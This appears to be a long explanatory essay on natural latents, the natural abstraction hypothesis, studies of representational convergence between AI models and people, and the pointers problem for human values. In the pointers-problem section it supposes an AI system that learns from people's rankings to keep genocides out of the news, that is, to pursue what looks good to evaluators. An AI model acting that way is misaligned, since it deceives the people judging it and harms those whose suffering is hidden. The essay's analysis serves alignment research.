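An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be worked out exactly from either of two observations alone, and the observations are independent once that quantity is known. The heights of fathers and sons don't meet this condition. They are correlated, partly because fathers and sons share genes, but we can't tell which genes they share from either man's height. The only quantity that can be worked out exactly from either height alone is a constant, which doesn't explain any of the correlation.

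Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent often doesn't exist, even approximately, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. The theorem guarantees that natural latents translate, but this falls well short of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which also requires most of the concepts people care about to be natural latents, or close to it. There are good physical reasons to believe this about the temperature of a gas. It is also plausible for "tree", since trees of one kind have a lot in common and each tree shows most of what they share. Whether anything similar holds for human values is a separate and harder question.

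### How much the agents must agree on

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two observations, which no two real agents do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail badly when their predictions are only approximately the same.

Two agents can make similar predictions without having any concepts in common. For example, Alice and Bob each consider two observations, both strings of a million bits. Alice is certain that the second string is a copy of the first. Bob thinks the strings are almost certainly random and unrelated, but gives a probability of $2^{-50}$ to Alice's view. If Alice is right, Bob's forecasts are worse than hers by 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the million bits in each string. But Alice's natural latent is the entire string, while a constant is good enough for Bob, because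 he expects the strings to share only about a billionth of a bit of information on average.

One commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* questioned whether agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in such a contrived way. Another wasn't sure that natural latents should survive small updates, since a single experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and a scientist who sees the result ought to reorganise her concepts. That is a fair point about learning, but an AI system and its makers will have seen different evidence, and the makers still need to know whether their concepts correspond to the system's.

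*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a partial remedy. Suppose a bank predicts share prices with a weighted average of several models, and "market conditions" is a natural latent in the average. If it stays approximately natural however the bank changes the weights, then it is approximately natural in every one of the models. If one of the models were just a random number generator, the bank could detect this, because "market conditions" would stop being approximately natural when that model was given more weight. But the bank can do this test only because it has all the models, and nobody can yet run it on the model of a future AI system.

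Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observations. Jenner, Lang and Chan showed why in their 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme, using the example of two particles on a line that are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. If you describe the particles by their two positions, you can tell from either position which side they are on, so that information is redundant. You could describe them equally well by their centre of mass and the distance between them. But you can't tell the side from the distance, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

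Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because influences travel through space from one place to the next. An animal's senses don't mix together distant parts of the world. The reviewers remained tentatively sceptical, since physicists constantly use centres of mass, which combine particles in different places. The 2025 paper assumes that the agents agree on the division. That is easy to accept for chunks of gas, but it is less obvious what the separate observations would be for a concept like "promise". Two agents that divided the evidence differently could both satisfy the conditions without their concepts matching.

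### The earlier theorems and the 2023 critique

Natural latents grew out of several earlier attempts to say mathematically what an abstraction is. One was the Telephone theorem, which Wentworth named after the game in which children pass on a whispered message. Take a chain of variables $M_1 \to M_2 \to M_3 \to \dots$ in which each depends only on the one before. The information that $M_n$ carries about $M_1$ can never increase along the chain, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far along the chain, then, each step loses almost nothing:

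$$P[M_1 \mid M_n] \approx P[M_1 \mid M_{n+1}] \quad \text{for large } n.$$

Whatever still reaches distant places arrives almost unchanged. Wentworth took this as support for the idea that distant parts of the world interact only through small summaries. Jenner, Lang and Chan, who wrote a formal proof of the theorem, objected that it puts no limit on the size of the summary, since a chain that perfectly copies every detail also satisfies it. They also pointed out that the theorem concerns infinite distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away, but at a great enough distance it is lost in the noise like everything else, so the concepts people use must come from intermediate distances.

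A second result, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, concerns data that can be condensed into a small summary. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses contains everything the tosses reveal about the coin's bias, however many there are. The theorem covers large systems in which each variable interacts with only a few others. If a small summary contains everything the variables reveal about some underlying parameters, then most of the system must follow an exponential family, a simple type of probability distribution that includes the normal distribution. Wentworth hoped to use this to describe natural abstractions efficiently, but his proof of the connection was wrong. He later gave an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

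Soares made a more basic objection in his own review of Wentworth's work, which was that the theorem assumes a small summary exists when the existence of small summaries is what needs explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and said he had kept confusing how small the underlying parameters are with whether a small summary of the evidence about them exists.

Soares was harsher about a third idea, which defined abstractions through resampling. The procedure picks one variable from a large collection, replaces it with a fresh draw consistent with all the others, and repeats this many times. Information carried by only one variable soon disappears, leaving the information that many variables share. Soares spent a long time trying to get a usable result from Wentworth and found that the theorem worked only for an infinite number of variables. He had hoped it would help explain a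 concept like "window", but there are only finitely many windows. He still liked the underlying idea, which he had also developed independently, and thought somebody could probably repair the theorem. But he expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would produce a vast number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which of them it used.

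Wentworth accepted much of the 2023 criticism. He agreed that the theory needed to cover finite cases, which he later said had been harder than he expected, and admitted that he had been overexcited in some of his claims. He defended his informal style, arguing that it wastes effort to make an idea rigorous before finding the right version of it.

Natural latents meet some of these objections. The first post on them, also titled *Natural Latents*, presented good handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The 2025 theorems apply to as few as two observations and have explicit error bounds, so Soares's complaint about windows no longer applies. His complaint about assuming small summaries still stands, because the theorems describe what follows if a natural latent exists and do not show that natural latents are common in the world.

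### Corrections and extensions since 2025

The 2025 paper concerns deterministic natural latents, which the observations must determine. Wentworth and Lorell had started with a looser kind called stochastic. A foggy mirror and goose pimples illustrate the difference. Both depend on the temperature of the room. Suppose that someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, and vice versa. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though neither the mirror nor the skin reveals it exactly. Redundancy here means only that the second observation adds nothing to the first:

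$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_1, X_2) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2).$$

The looser condition weakens the guarantee. In the example of the shared bit, Alice could add the result of a coin toss in another country to her latent variable. The combined variable would still be a stochastic natural latent, because the toss is independent of both observations. But Bob could not work out how the coin landed. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents in a version of the paper dated March 2025, and the forum post accompanying the later version of *Natural Latents* calls the earlier work mediocre, mainly for this reason.

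Switching to deterministic latents would lose no generality if every approximate stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. For the mirror and the goose pimples, the deterministic latent might be whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror, as long as goose pimples appear at about the same temperature. In August 2025 *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a general proof, and the paper followed weeks later. Then Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, but Wentworth and Lorell lost their assurance that deterministic latents are general enough.

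The conjecture itself continued to look true. In January 2026 *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reported a numerical search in which the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026 Lorell completed a new proof, after about a month of work with large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it establishes that

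$$\text{deterministic error} \;\le\; C \times \text{stochastic error}$$

for any two observations with finitely many possible values, where each error is the sum of the errors on all the conditions and $C = 1771$. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean and confirmed that the proof covers his version too. That matters because a computer can certify a proof of the wrong statement.

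A factor of 1771 is too large for most practical purposes. Guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error below 0.1 bits would require a stochastic one with an error below about 0.00006 bits. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, which relaxes the requirement to about 0.001 bits, but the factor can't go below about 1.95. They have also extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on the number. No proof yet is easy for a person to read, and one of the contributors doubted that the problem was especially important to the wider programme.

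A natural latent is a single variable, but people's ontologies contain many concepts at different levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the approach to models that are closer to this. For example, if points on a page form four clusters, grouped into two pairs, a good model has a variable for the position of each pair, another for the position of each cluster, and perhaps one for a shape that all the clusters share. Condensation scores a model on how efficiently it assigns each piece of information to exactly the observations it affects. If two models both score perfectly, each concept in one is a function of the corresponding concept in the other, together with the more general concepts above it. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Like the original theorem, condensation works well only when a few observations are enough to reveal the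 general concepts behind them.

### From the theorems to trained networks

None of these results shows that trained neural networks learn natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they do. First, a system with limited memory that predicts one part of the world from another will tend to keep the smallest summary sufficient for the prediction. When a natural latent exists, it is that summary. Second, a system that must handle missing or unreliable inputs will tend to track variables it can recover from several of them, and a natural latent is the largest such variable. Both arguments are reasonable, but turning either into a theorem would require a theory of what training finds with a given amount of data and computing power.

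A network could plausibly contain a mediator. If it reads $X_1$, forms an internal state and bases its predictions about $X_2$ entirely on that state, then the state mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the distribution the network predicts. But the state may consist of many thousands of numbers. The theorem guarantees only that some function of those numbers gives Alice's concept, and that function could be extremely complicated.

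Jenner, Lang and Chan gave an extreme example from cryptography. Some ways of scrambling a message are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, so the conditional entropy of the message given the scrambled version is zero, yet nobody can read it. Wentworth agreed completely with this criticism in 2023 and said that the representation of abstractions had become his main line of work. The 2025 theorems still deal only with information, but an engineer who wants to find "tree" inside a network needs a function short enough to discover and quick enough to run.

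Natural latents at least give researchers something definite to look for. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching data for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two, because that pattern indicates a stochastic natural latent and is fairly easy to test for. Researchers would then compute the deterministic variable that the three share and check whether a trained network represents it.

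## Whether different minds converge on the same concepts

Strictly speaking, two minds share a concept when someone who knew one mind's version could work out the other's, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Minds converge when their concepts become more alike as they get better at modelling the same environment. Two AI models could therefore agree quite a lot without converging, if they had agreed just as much when they were less capable, or be converging while still agreeing on very little.

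AI models might learn the same concepts as one another, and they might also learn the same concepts as people. Systems far more capable than today's might keep or lose whatever concepts current systems share with people. Alignment depends mostly on whether very capable systems share people's concepts, but most measurements compare AI models with one another, because researchers can read out everything inside both models.

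### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, training data and task. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that a more basic reality lies behind the things we see. A photograph of a lighthouse and the caption "a lighthouse at dusk" can come from the same scene. If the hypothesis is right, a good model of images and a good model of text should represent such scenes in similar ways.

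A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The positions in these lists mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare the relations between inputs rather than the individual numbers. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether images with similar representations in a vision model had captions with similar representations in a language model.

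Their main measure was mutual nearest neighbours, or mKNN. For each image, it takes the $k$ images closest to it in the vision model and the $k$ captions closest to its caption in the language model, and finds what fraction of the two sets match. The score is the average over all $n$ images:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in the two models. With $k=10$, if three of the lighthouse's ten neighbours match, it contributes 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

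Another common measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses the degree of similarity between every pair of inputs. Each model gives a table $K$ with one entry for each pair. After centring the tables, which removes the averages, CKA measures how closely they match:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B\rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}.$$

CKA equals 1 if one centred similarity table is a scaled copy of the other. Two models can score well on mKNN and badly on CKA if they place the same items close together but differ in how far apart they place items overall. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA.

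### Similarity that arises by chance

Two unrelated networks don't score zero on CKA. If a researcher shuffles the captions so that each image has a random partner, the average score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d_A\, d_B}}{n-1},$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. For 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 100, this is about 0.1. For effective dimensions of 500, it is about 0.49. Larger models can therefore look more alike simply because their representations have more dimensions. For mKNN the average after shuffling is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 here, whatever the size of the models.

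Deeper models also have more chances to get a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare the representations in every layer of one model with those in every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the pairing many times and recomputed the highest score each time. Then they set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$ to

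$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using Huh and colleagues' set-up. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on local neighbourhoods (which things are close to which), but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

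### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the CKA trend. The threshold comes from the highest score after shuffling, so it depends mostly on the layers with the largest effective dimensions, which are not necessarily the layers where the two models really agree. If one layer's effective dimension grows quickly as models get bigger, the threshold also rises quickly and can cancel out a real increase in similarity in other layers.

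They tested four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only for Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. Trends in a version of CKA that averages zero under shuffling also stayed almost unchanged. So the trend disappeared partly because of how Gröger and colleagues combined the layers, and whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

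The reply also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, the researchers predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the highest score would preserve the sign of the trend, but it reversed to −0.88. They also found that a small change in preprocessing could matter more than these problems. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, a simpler normalisation of the representations changed the mKNN trend from 0.84 to −0.92. This sensitivity is a problem for both sides because the trend is the best supported in the debate.

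### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Models may agree on relations between inputs at every scale and disagree only about distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with minimum spanning trees. If each input is a town, the minimum spanning tree is the shortest road network that connects them all. The overlap between two models' trees tended to grow with capability, even after correction for chance, which suggested convergence beyond local neighbourhoods.

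You et al. then weighted each shared connection less the more the two models disagreed about its length. A 10% disagreement reduced the weight to about 0.91 under the most tolerant setting, and to below 0.0001 under a setting a hundred times stricter. The trend gradually flattened as the requirement became stricter, so the models agreed much more about which things were connected than about exact distances.

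The trees contain limited information about the overall arrangement of points. Every minimum spanning tree links each point to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but with no clear trend by model size.

Agreement also depends on how fine the comparison is. Shi and colleagues found that the typical mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the image set grew from 256 to 16,384. The ten images closest to a picture of a dog might be other animals in the smaller set, but dogs in similar poses in the larger one. The lower score is still about 14 times chance, and the overlap was nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. So the models agree on coarse groupings far more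 than on fine ones. This is encouraging for a concept like "dog", but much less so if an engineer needs a concept's exact boundary.

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for shared neighbours without shared distances. They model a representation of an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\bigl(Z(X)\odot M(X)\bigr) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $Z(X)$ lists which attributes the input has, such as "tower" and "sea" for the lighthouse. $M(X)$ gives a particular model's weight for each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $A$ turns the result into the model's own numbers. If all good models share the same $Z$ but differ in $A$ and $M$, inputs with many attributes in common will be close together in every model, though the exact distances will vary.

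The noise should shrink as a model sees more examples. In line with this, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones, and their disagreement fell roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency. Models may therefore agree least on concepts that people seldom write about.

### Untrained models and unused information

In one test, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that 14 trained language models were less alike than untrained versions with random connections. Across 800 reasoning problems, the trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, against 0.864 for the untrained ones. mKNN with five neighbours gave the same ordering, 0.435 against 0.592. If shared concepts come from learning about the same world, training should have made the models more alike.

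Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their common design and the problems themselves. A high score between two language models is therefore poor evidence of shared concepts. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the study used CKA without correcting for chance, and the score for trained models fell from 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer stabilized to 0.274 in the layers afterwards.

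Common design is a less plausible explanation of agreement between images and captions. A network must be trained before it can link a photograph of a lighthouse to the word "lighthouse", and shuffling the captions tests whether the agreement depends on such links. The comparison across images and text is therefore better evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, even though the scores are lower.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal state whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. Because the classifier did only slightly better than guessing the more common outcome,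 there may not have been much shared information to remove, so the result is weak evidence that models don't use the information they share.

How a system uses a representation matters because similarity scores can't determine what the representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose part of a network becomes active for dogs and for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes activate by mistake, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks that responded in exactly the same way would get a perfect similarity score under either interpretation. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with the representation, which requires examining the network's internal workings.

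### No single list of features

Interpretability researchers often analyse a network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features correspond to things people recognise. If every capable model had the same discrete set of concepts, sparse autoencoders might be expected to find it. Bangachev and colleagues did find that vision and language models often agreed more on these features than on the original representations.

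However, which features appear on the list depends on how long the researcher makes it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Patrick Leask and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. The larger ones captured information the smaller ones had missed, so the smaller lists were incomplete. But making the autoencoders larger didn't produce basic units either. A feature for Einstein in one list could be broken down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

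This counts against the hope that an engineer could run a standard tool and get the single correct list of a model's concepts. Such a list may still exist, since the tool may just be bad at finding it. People have both the concept "Einstein" and the concept "scientist", and nobody takes this to mean that human concepts are arbitrary.

### Comparing models with people

Nobody can read out a person's representations as a list of numbers, so psychologists infer them from people's judgements. In one standard task, people see three objects and pick the odd one out. Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to language models and to models that also take images, and in 2025 they reported results from 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. They summarised each object with 66 numbers, most of which had a recognisable meaning. The objects fell into groups much like those in human judgements, and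 the numbers also matched activity patterns in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places.

The agreement is weaker for finer distinctions. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with data from classic experiments on how people categorise things. The models' broad categories matched human ones fairly well, but their representations poorly captured differences in typicality, such as people's view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues concluded that the models compress information more aggressively than people, who keep details that are useful in context.

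Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found a different mismatch in vision models in 2025. People organise things at several levels, so that a poodle is also a dog, an animal and a living thing, but the models failed to capture all of these levels. The researchers trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models agreed with people more and also did better on other tasks, including recognising unfamiliar kinds of images. The models hadn't learned the human arrangement on their own, but a defender of natural abstractions could reasonably count the improvement on other tasks as evidence in their favour.

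Training on human data could explain a lot of this agreement. A language model is trained on an enormous number of sentences in which people sort objects into categories, so it can answer the odd-one-out question as people would without having found those categories independently. Gröger and colleagues also included vision model families such as DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. This is only a partial check, because people took those photographs and tend to photograph things they have words for.

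The systems in these studies all learned from material that people made or selected, so the studies can't separate the effect of the world's structure from the effect of human influence. The distinction matters to an engineer only if future systems depend less on human data. An AI system that learned mostly by trial and error, in environments with few traces of people, would be less likely to acquire human categories.

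### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes a weaker claim that fits this evidence. It suggests that different minds arrive at the same concept when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures, but may not if something about their design changes. The essay compares this to convergent evolution in biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors, but they ended up with similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look nothing like sharks, partly because they have no backbone.

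Some of the pressures affect any physical mind. Computation takes time and energy, so almost any mind will benefit from treating an apple as a single object instead of tracking its atoms. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic, geometry and rough notion of an object. If they also lived at a similar scale and did similar things, they would probably have concepts like "container" and "obstacle". They would have "chair", "money" and "promise" only if they studied people.

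The essay's main evidence that convergence depends on design comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels a picture of an apple correctly, but a change that people barely notice can make it label the picture "toaster" with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to look at each picture at several resolutions and label it consistently. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain had a dark outline, and the white of the cloud looked like snow. Both kinds of classifier label ordinary pictures as people do, but only the second kind's labels still roughly match people's when someone searches for pictures that will fool it.

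A defender of natural abstractions could answer that ordinary classifiers are weak and that the better design brought them closer to the natural concept. That is possible, but someone had to choose that design, and the results on ordinary pictures gave little sign that anything was wrong.

The two hypotheses make many of the same predictions. According to the essay, the world sometimes supplies small, stable summaries, and natural latents are one important source of convergence. But the essay argues that agreement between similar learners does not show that a concept belongs to the world, because the agreement could come from the learners' similarity. The untrained language models are an extreme example of agreement that comes from similarity.

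One reply to the essay asked how its view really differed from the natural abstraction hypothesis. The commenter argued that if the only pressures needed are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, nearly every capable mind will face them, and convergence will be as broad as the hypothesis claims. Requiring further shared pressures, the commenter thought, would give up the strength that made the hypothesis interesting. Researchers could test this by removing shared pressures one at a time, changing the design, the senses, the data and the task, and seeing which concepts still appear. Existing comparisons change some of these, but all of them have used human data.

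### Whether better prediction requires different concepts

Even if today's models share many human concepts, far more capable ones might not. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that the concepts people use to predict the world leave too much error for a powerful AI system. According to the argument, no ontology close to the human one can reduce that error enough, so the system must use either a simple ontology that is very different from ours or a very complicated one. The system could still understand people perfectly well by modeling their flawed concepts as facts about them, but it wouldn't think in those concepts itself.

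The last step is convincing, since a historian can explain what medieval doctors meant by the four humours without believing in them. The claim that much better predictions need very different concepts is doubtful. The ideal gas law is inaccurate at high pressure, and physicists improved it by correcting for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The improved equation still uses pressure, volume and temperature. However, better physics does sometimes leave an old concept without an obvious counterpart. The diamond-making system described earlier loses track of its goal when it replaces atoms with smaller particles in its model of physics.

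The mathematics of natural latents helps distinguish these cases. Suppose a botanist can recognise an oak from its leaves alone or from its bark alone, and the two methods almost always agree. That agreement is a fact about the world, so an accurate predictor must assign it high probability. If a variable in the predictor's model explains why those leaves go with that bark, that variable approximately determines whether the tree is an oak. This follows from applying the theorem that a mediator determines any redundant variable to the predictor's own probabilities. The result holds even if the botanist predicts less accurately than the predictor does.

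People long treated jade as one kind of stone, but chemists discovered that the name covers two minerals. Someone who sorted stones by appearance would put jade in one category, while someone who sorted them by composition would use two and could predict their properties better. The old concept is easy to define using the new ones, since jade is either of the two minerals, but other concepts may not be as easy to recover.

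In the same discussion, Wentworth described a more extreme possibility, mostly as devil's advocate: a system that simulates everything with quantum fields. It could hold a conversation by simulating the effects of different sounds from its speaker and choosing the sounds with the best results. As in the molecule-by-molecule simulation described earlier, human concepts would be somewhere in the simulation, but the system wouldn't reason with them. If someone asked it to improve a company, it would need a description of "company" in terms of fields. The other commenter responded that the system could find one by predicting whether a person would count each thing as part of the company.

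That response shows that a system which predicts people accurately has access to their concepts, at least for cases a person could judge, but the system may not use them. No real system has enough computing power to run such a simulation, so the pressure towards natural abstractions remains. A system with more computing power could use finer summaries than people do, but the coarse ones would still be useful for quick reasoning, just as engineers who know quantum mechanics still talk about beams and bolts.

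The claim that better predictors will use different concepts is therefore not true in general, but it has some merit where human concepts predict badly. People already predict the motion of planets very well, so a better predictor would gain little by dropping the concept "planet". People are much worse at predicting each other, and a system that did this far better might well sort motives, moods and relationships into categories that no human language has.

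## The things people value and human values themselves

Two members of a town council can agree exactly on which land counts as forest and still disagree about whether to clear it. They share a concept of something people value, but one ranks the forest above new housing and the other ranks it below. Even if an AI system learned the concept "forest" perfectly from both of them, that concept would not be enough to decide whether to clear the land.

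De Font-Reaulx represents each of a person's values as a pair $\langle o, v\rangle$. The outcome $o$ is a way the world could be, such as the forest still standing in fifty years. The number $v$ is how good the person would judge that outcome to be if they encountered it, so people can have values about things they have never considered. If "forest" is a natural abstraction, a capable AI system probably has the concepts to describe $o$, but it can't learn $v$ from those concepts.

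A commenter on LessWrong gave an extreme example of shared concepts without shared values. Suppose everyone describes the world with only two states, "good" and "bad", and two actions, "stay" and "swap". Everyone then agrees that they should swap whenever the world is bad. But if they disagree completely about which real situations are bad, they will also disagree completely about what to do in practice.

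### The pointers problem

Even describing $o$ is hard. Wentworth explained why in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), and called the difficulty the primary conceptual barrier to alignment at the time. People want the world itself to be a certain way. For instance, they want other people to be happy, not just to look happy. But "happy" and "people" are concepts in a human world model, and some human concepts don't correspond to anything real. If someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy, it isn't clear what an AI system should do. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another mind's world model, corresponds to the latent variables that a person's values are about.

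A system that fails to solve this problem may learn to pursue what looks good to people. Wentworth imagines one that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. Pictures of a few other worlds include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may learn from these rankings that people want genocides kept out of the news.

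People could rank the system's proposed actions instead of pictures, but then they would have to predict the consequences. Someone living before modern science couldn't sensibly rank a plan involving genetic engineering, because nothing in their world model would correspond to a gene.

Watching what people do also leaves gaps, even if they are perfectly rational. Suppose a woman cares about her family's happiness, $X_1$, and about the happiness of a stranger she will never affect, $X_2$. She chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value, which is

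$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[u_1(X_1) \mid a] + \mathbb{E}[u_2(X_2)].$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it never affects her choice. She would behave the same way if she didn't care about the stranger. She could say that she cares, but then the system has to decide whether to believe her.

Wentworth concludes that an AI system may make bad predictions if it uses the person's world model, but if it uses a better one, the things the person values may not be defined in it. Natural abstractions can resolve this dilemma in some cases. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could discover that examining one tree gives information about others. If "tree" is close to a natural latent, the system should be able to use its own better model and still identify trees. Ghosts correspond to no such pattern, and many things people care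 about, such as a family's honour, are somewhere in between.

### What Wentworth's 70% was about

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth worded his 70% estimate as being about human values. He later said it was for a different claim: that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the things people value are natural abstractions. By then he gave that claim a probability of 85% or more. He was agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction. He admitted that the essay had explained the distinction poorly, and said that nearly everyone he had talked to about it had missed the point.

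The point was easy to miss because the essay does argue that human values are findable. It compares them to the branching patterns of trees. The concept "tree" combines a lot of information that divides roughly into parts, one of which is how trees branch. Similarly, the concept "human" combines information about people, and part of that information is what they value. Wentworth said in 2020 that much of his uncertainty was about how to treat such properties of natural abstractions.

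His main reason for doubt is that values vary between cultures far more than judgements about what counts as a tree. Redundancy, one of the conditions for a natural latent, makes this doubt more precise. If the two observations are people from distant cultures, redundancy requires that we can learn the variable from either person alone. Studying one of them might show us that humans dislike pain and love their children, but not how the other ranks loyalty against honesty. The redundant part of human values could therefore be quite small. If the observations are instead two years in one person's life, each year may reveal much the same priorities, so an individual's values could be close to a natural latent even if humanity's values are not.

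Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in an environment of mostly human minds. His optimism about the things people value is easier to defend. People disagree about why liberty matters and what they would give up for it, but they could hardly argue about it without roughly sharing the concept. This is only weak evidence that AI systems would learn the same concept, because the people arguing all have human brains.

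### The argument from prediction

"Human values are a natural abstraction" could mean that most minds would form the concept on their own, or only that minds that deal with people would form it. Another commenter illustrated this distinction with shapes. Most alien civilisations would have a concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body until they dealt with people, when they would soon need a concept of it. Human values are much more likely to resemble the human body than the sphere, but this may be enough for AI systems that deal with people.

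The argument that such systems will have a concept of human values depends on three premises:

1. People are roughly goal-directed, so that what they do depends largely on what they value.
2. The cheapest way to predict people accurately is to represent their goals.
3. Those goals are compact, meaning that they take little to describe for a mind that already has concepts of the things people value.

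If all three are true, a good predictor of people will contain human values as a compact variable, which an engineer could look for. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* similarly suggests that any agent that models other agents will probably have the concept "what this agent values". It adds that humans may be too incoherent and confused for their values to mean anything definite.

Predicting what people do can take less information if the predictor stores their goals instead of their individual actions. In a town with 100 junctions where four roads meet, a predictor could store which road a woman takes at each junction on her way to work, which takes two bits per junction, or 200 bits. It could instead store her destination, which takes about 7 bits, and work out the route. The map and the route-finding method also take space, but the predictor can reuse them for everyone in town.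 If a road closes, a predictor that stores her destination only has to recalculate the route, whereas the stored turns become useless.

The saving is real, but the goal in this example is an office, which she doesn't value for its own sake. The predictor can work out her route without knowing that she works to support her children. If the office closes, though, knowing this helps predict that she will look for another job. So predicting people over long periods and in unusual circumstances encourages a system to learn their deeper goals much more than predicting routine behaviour does.

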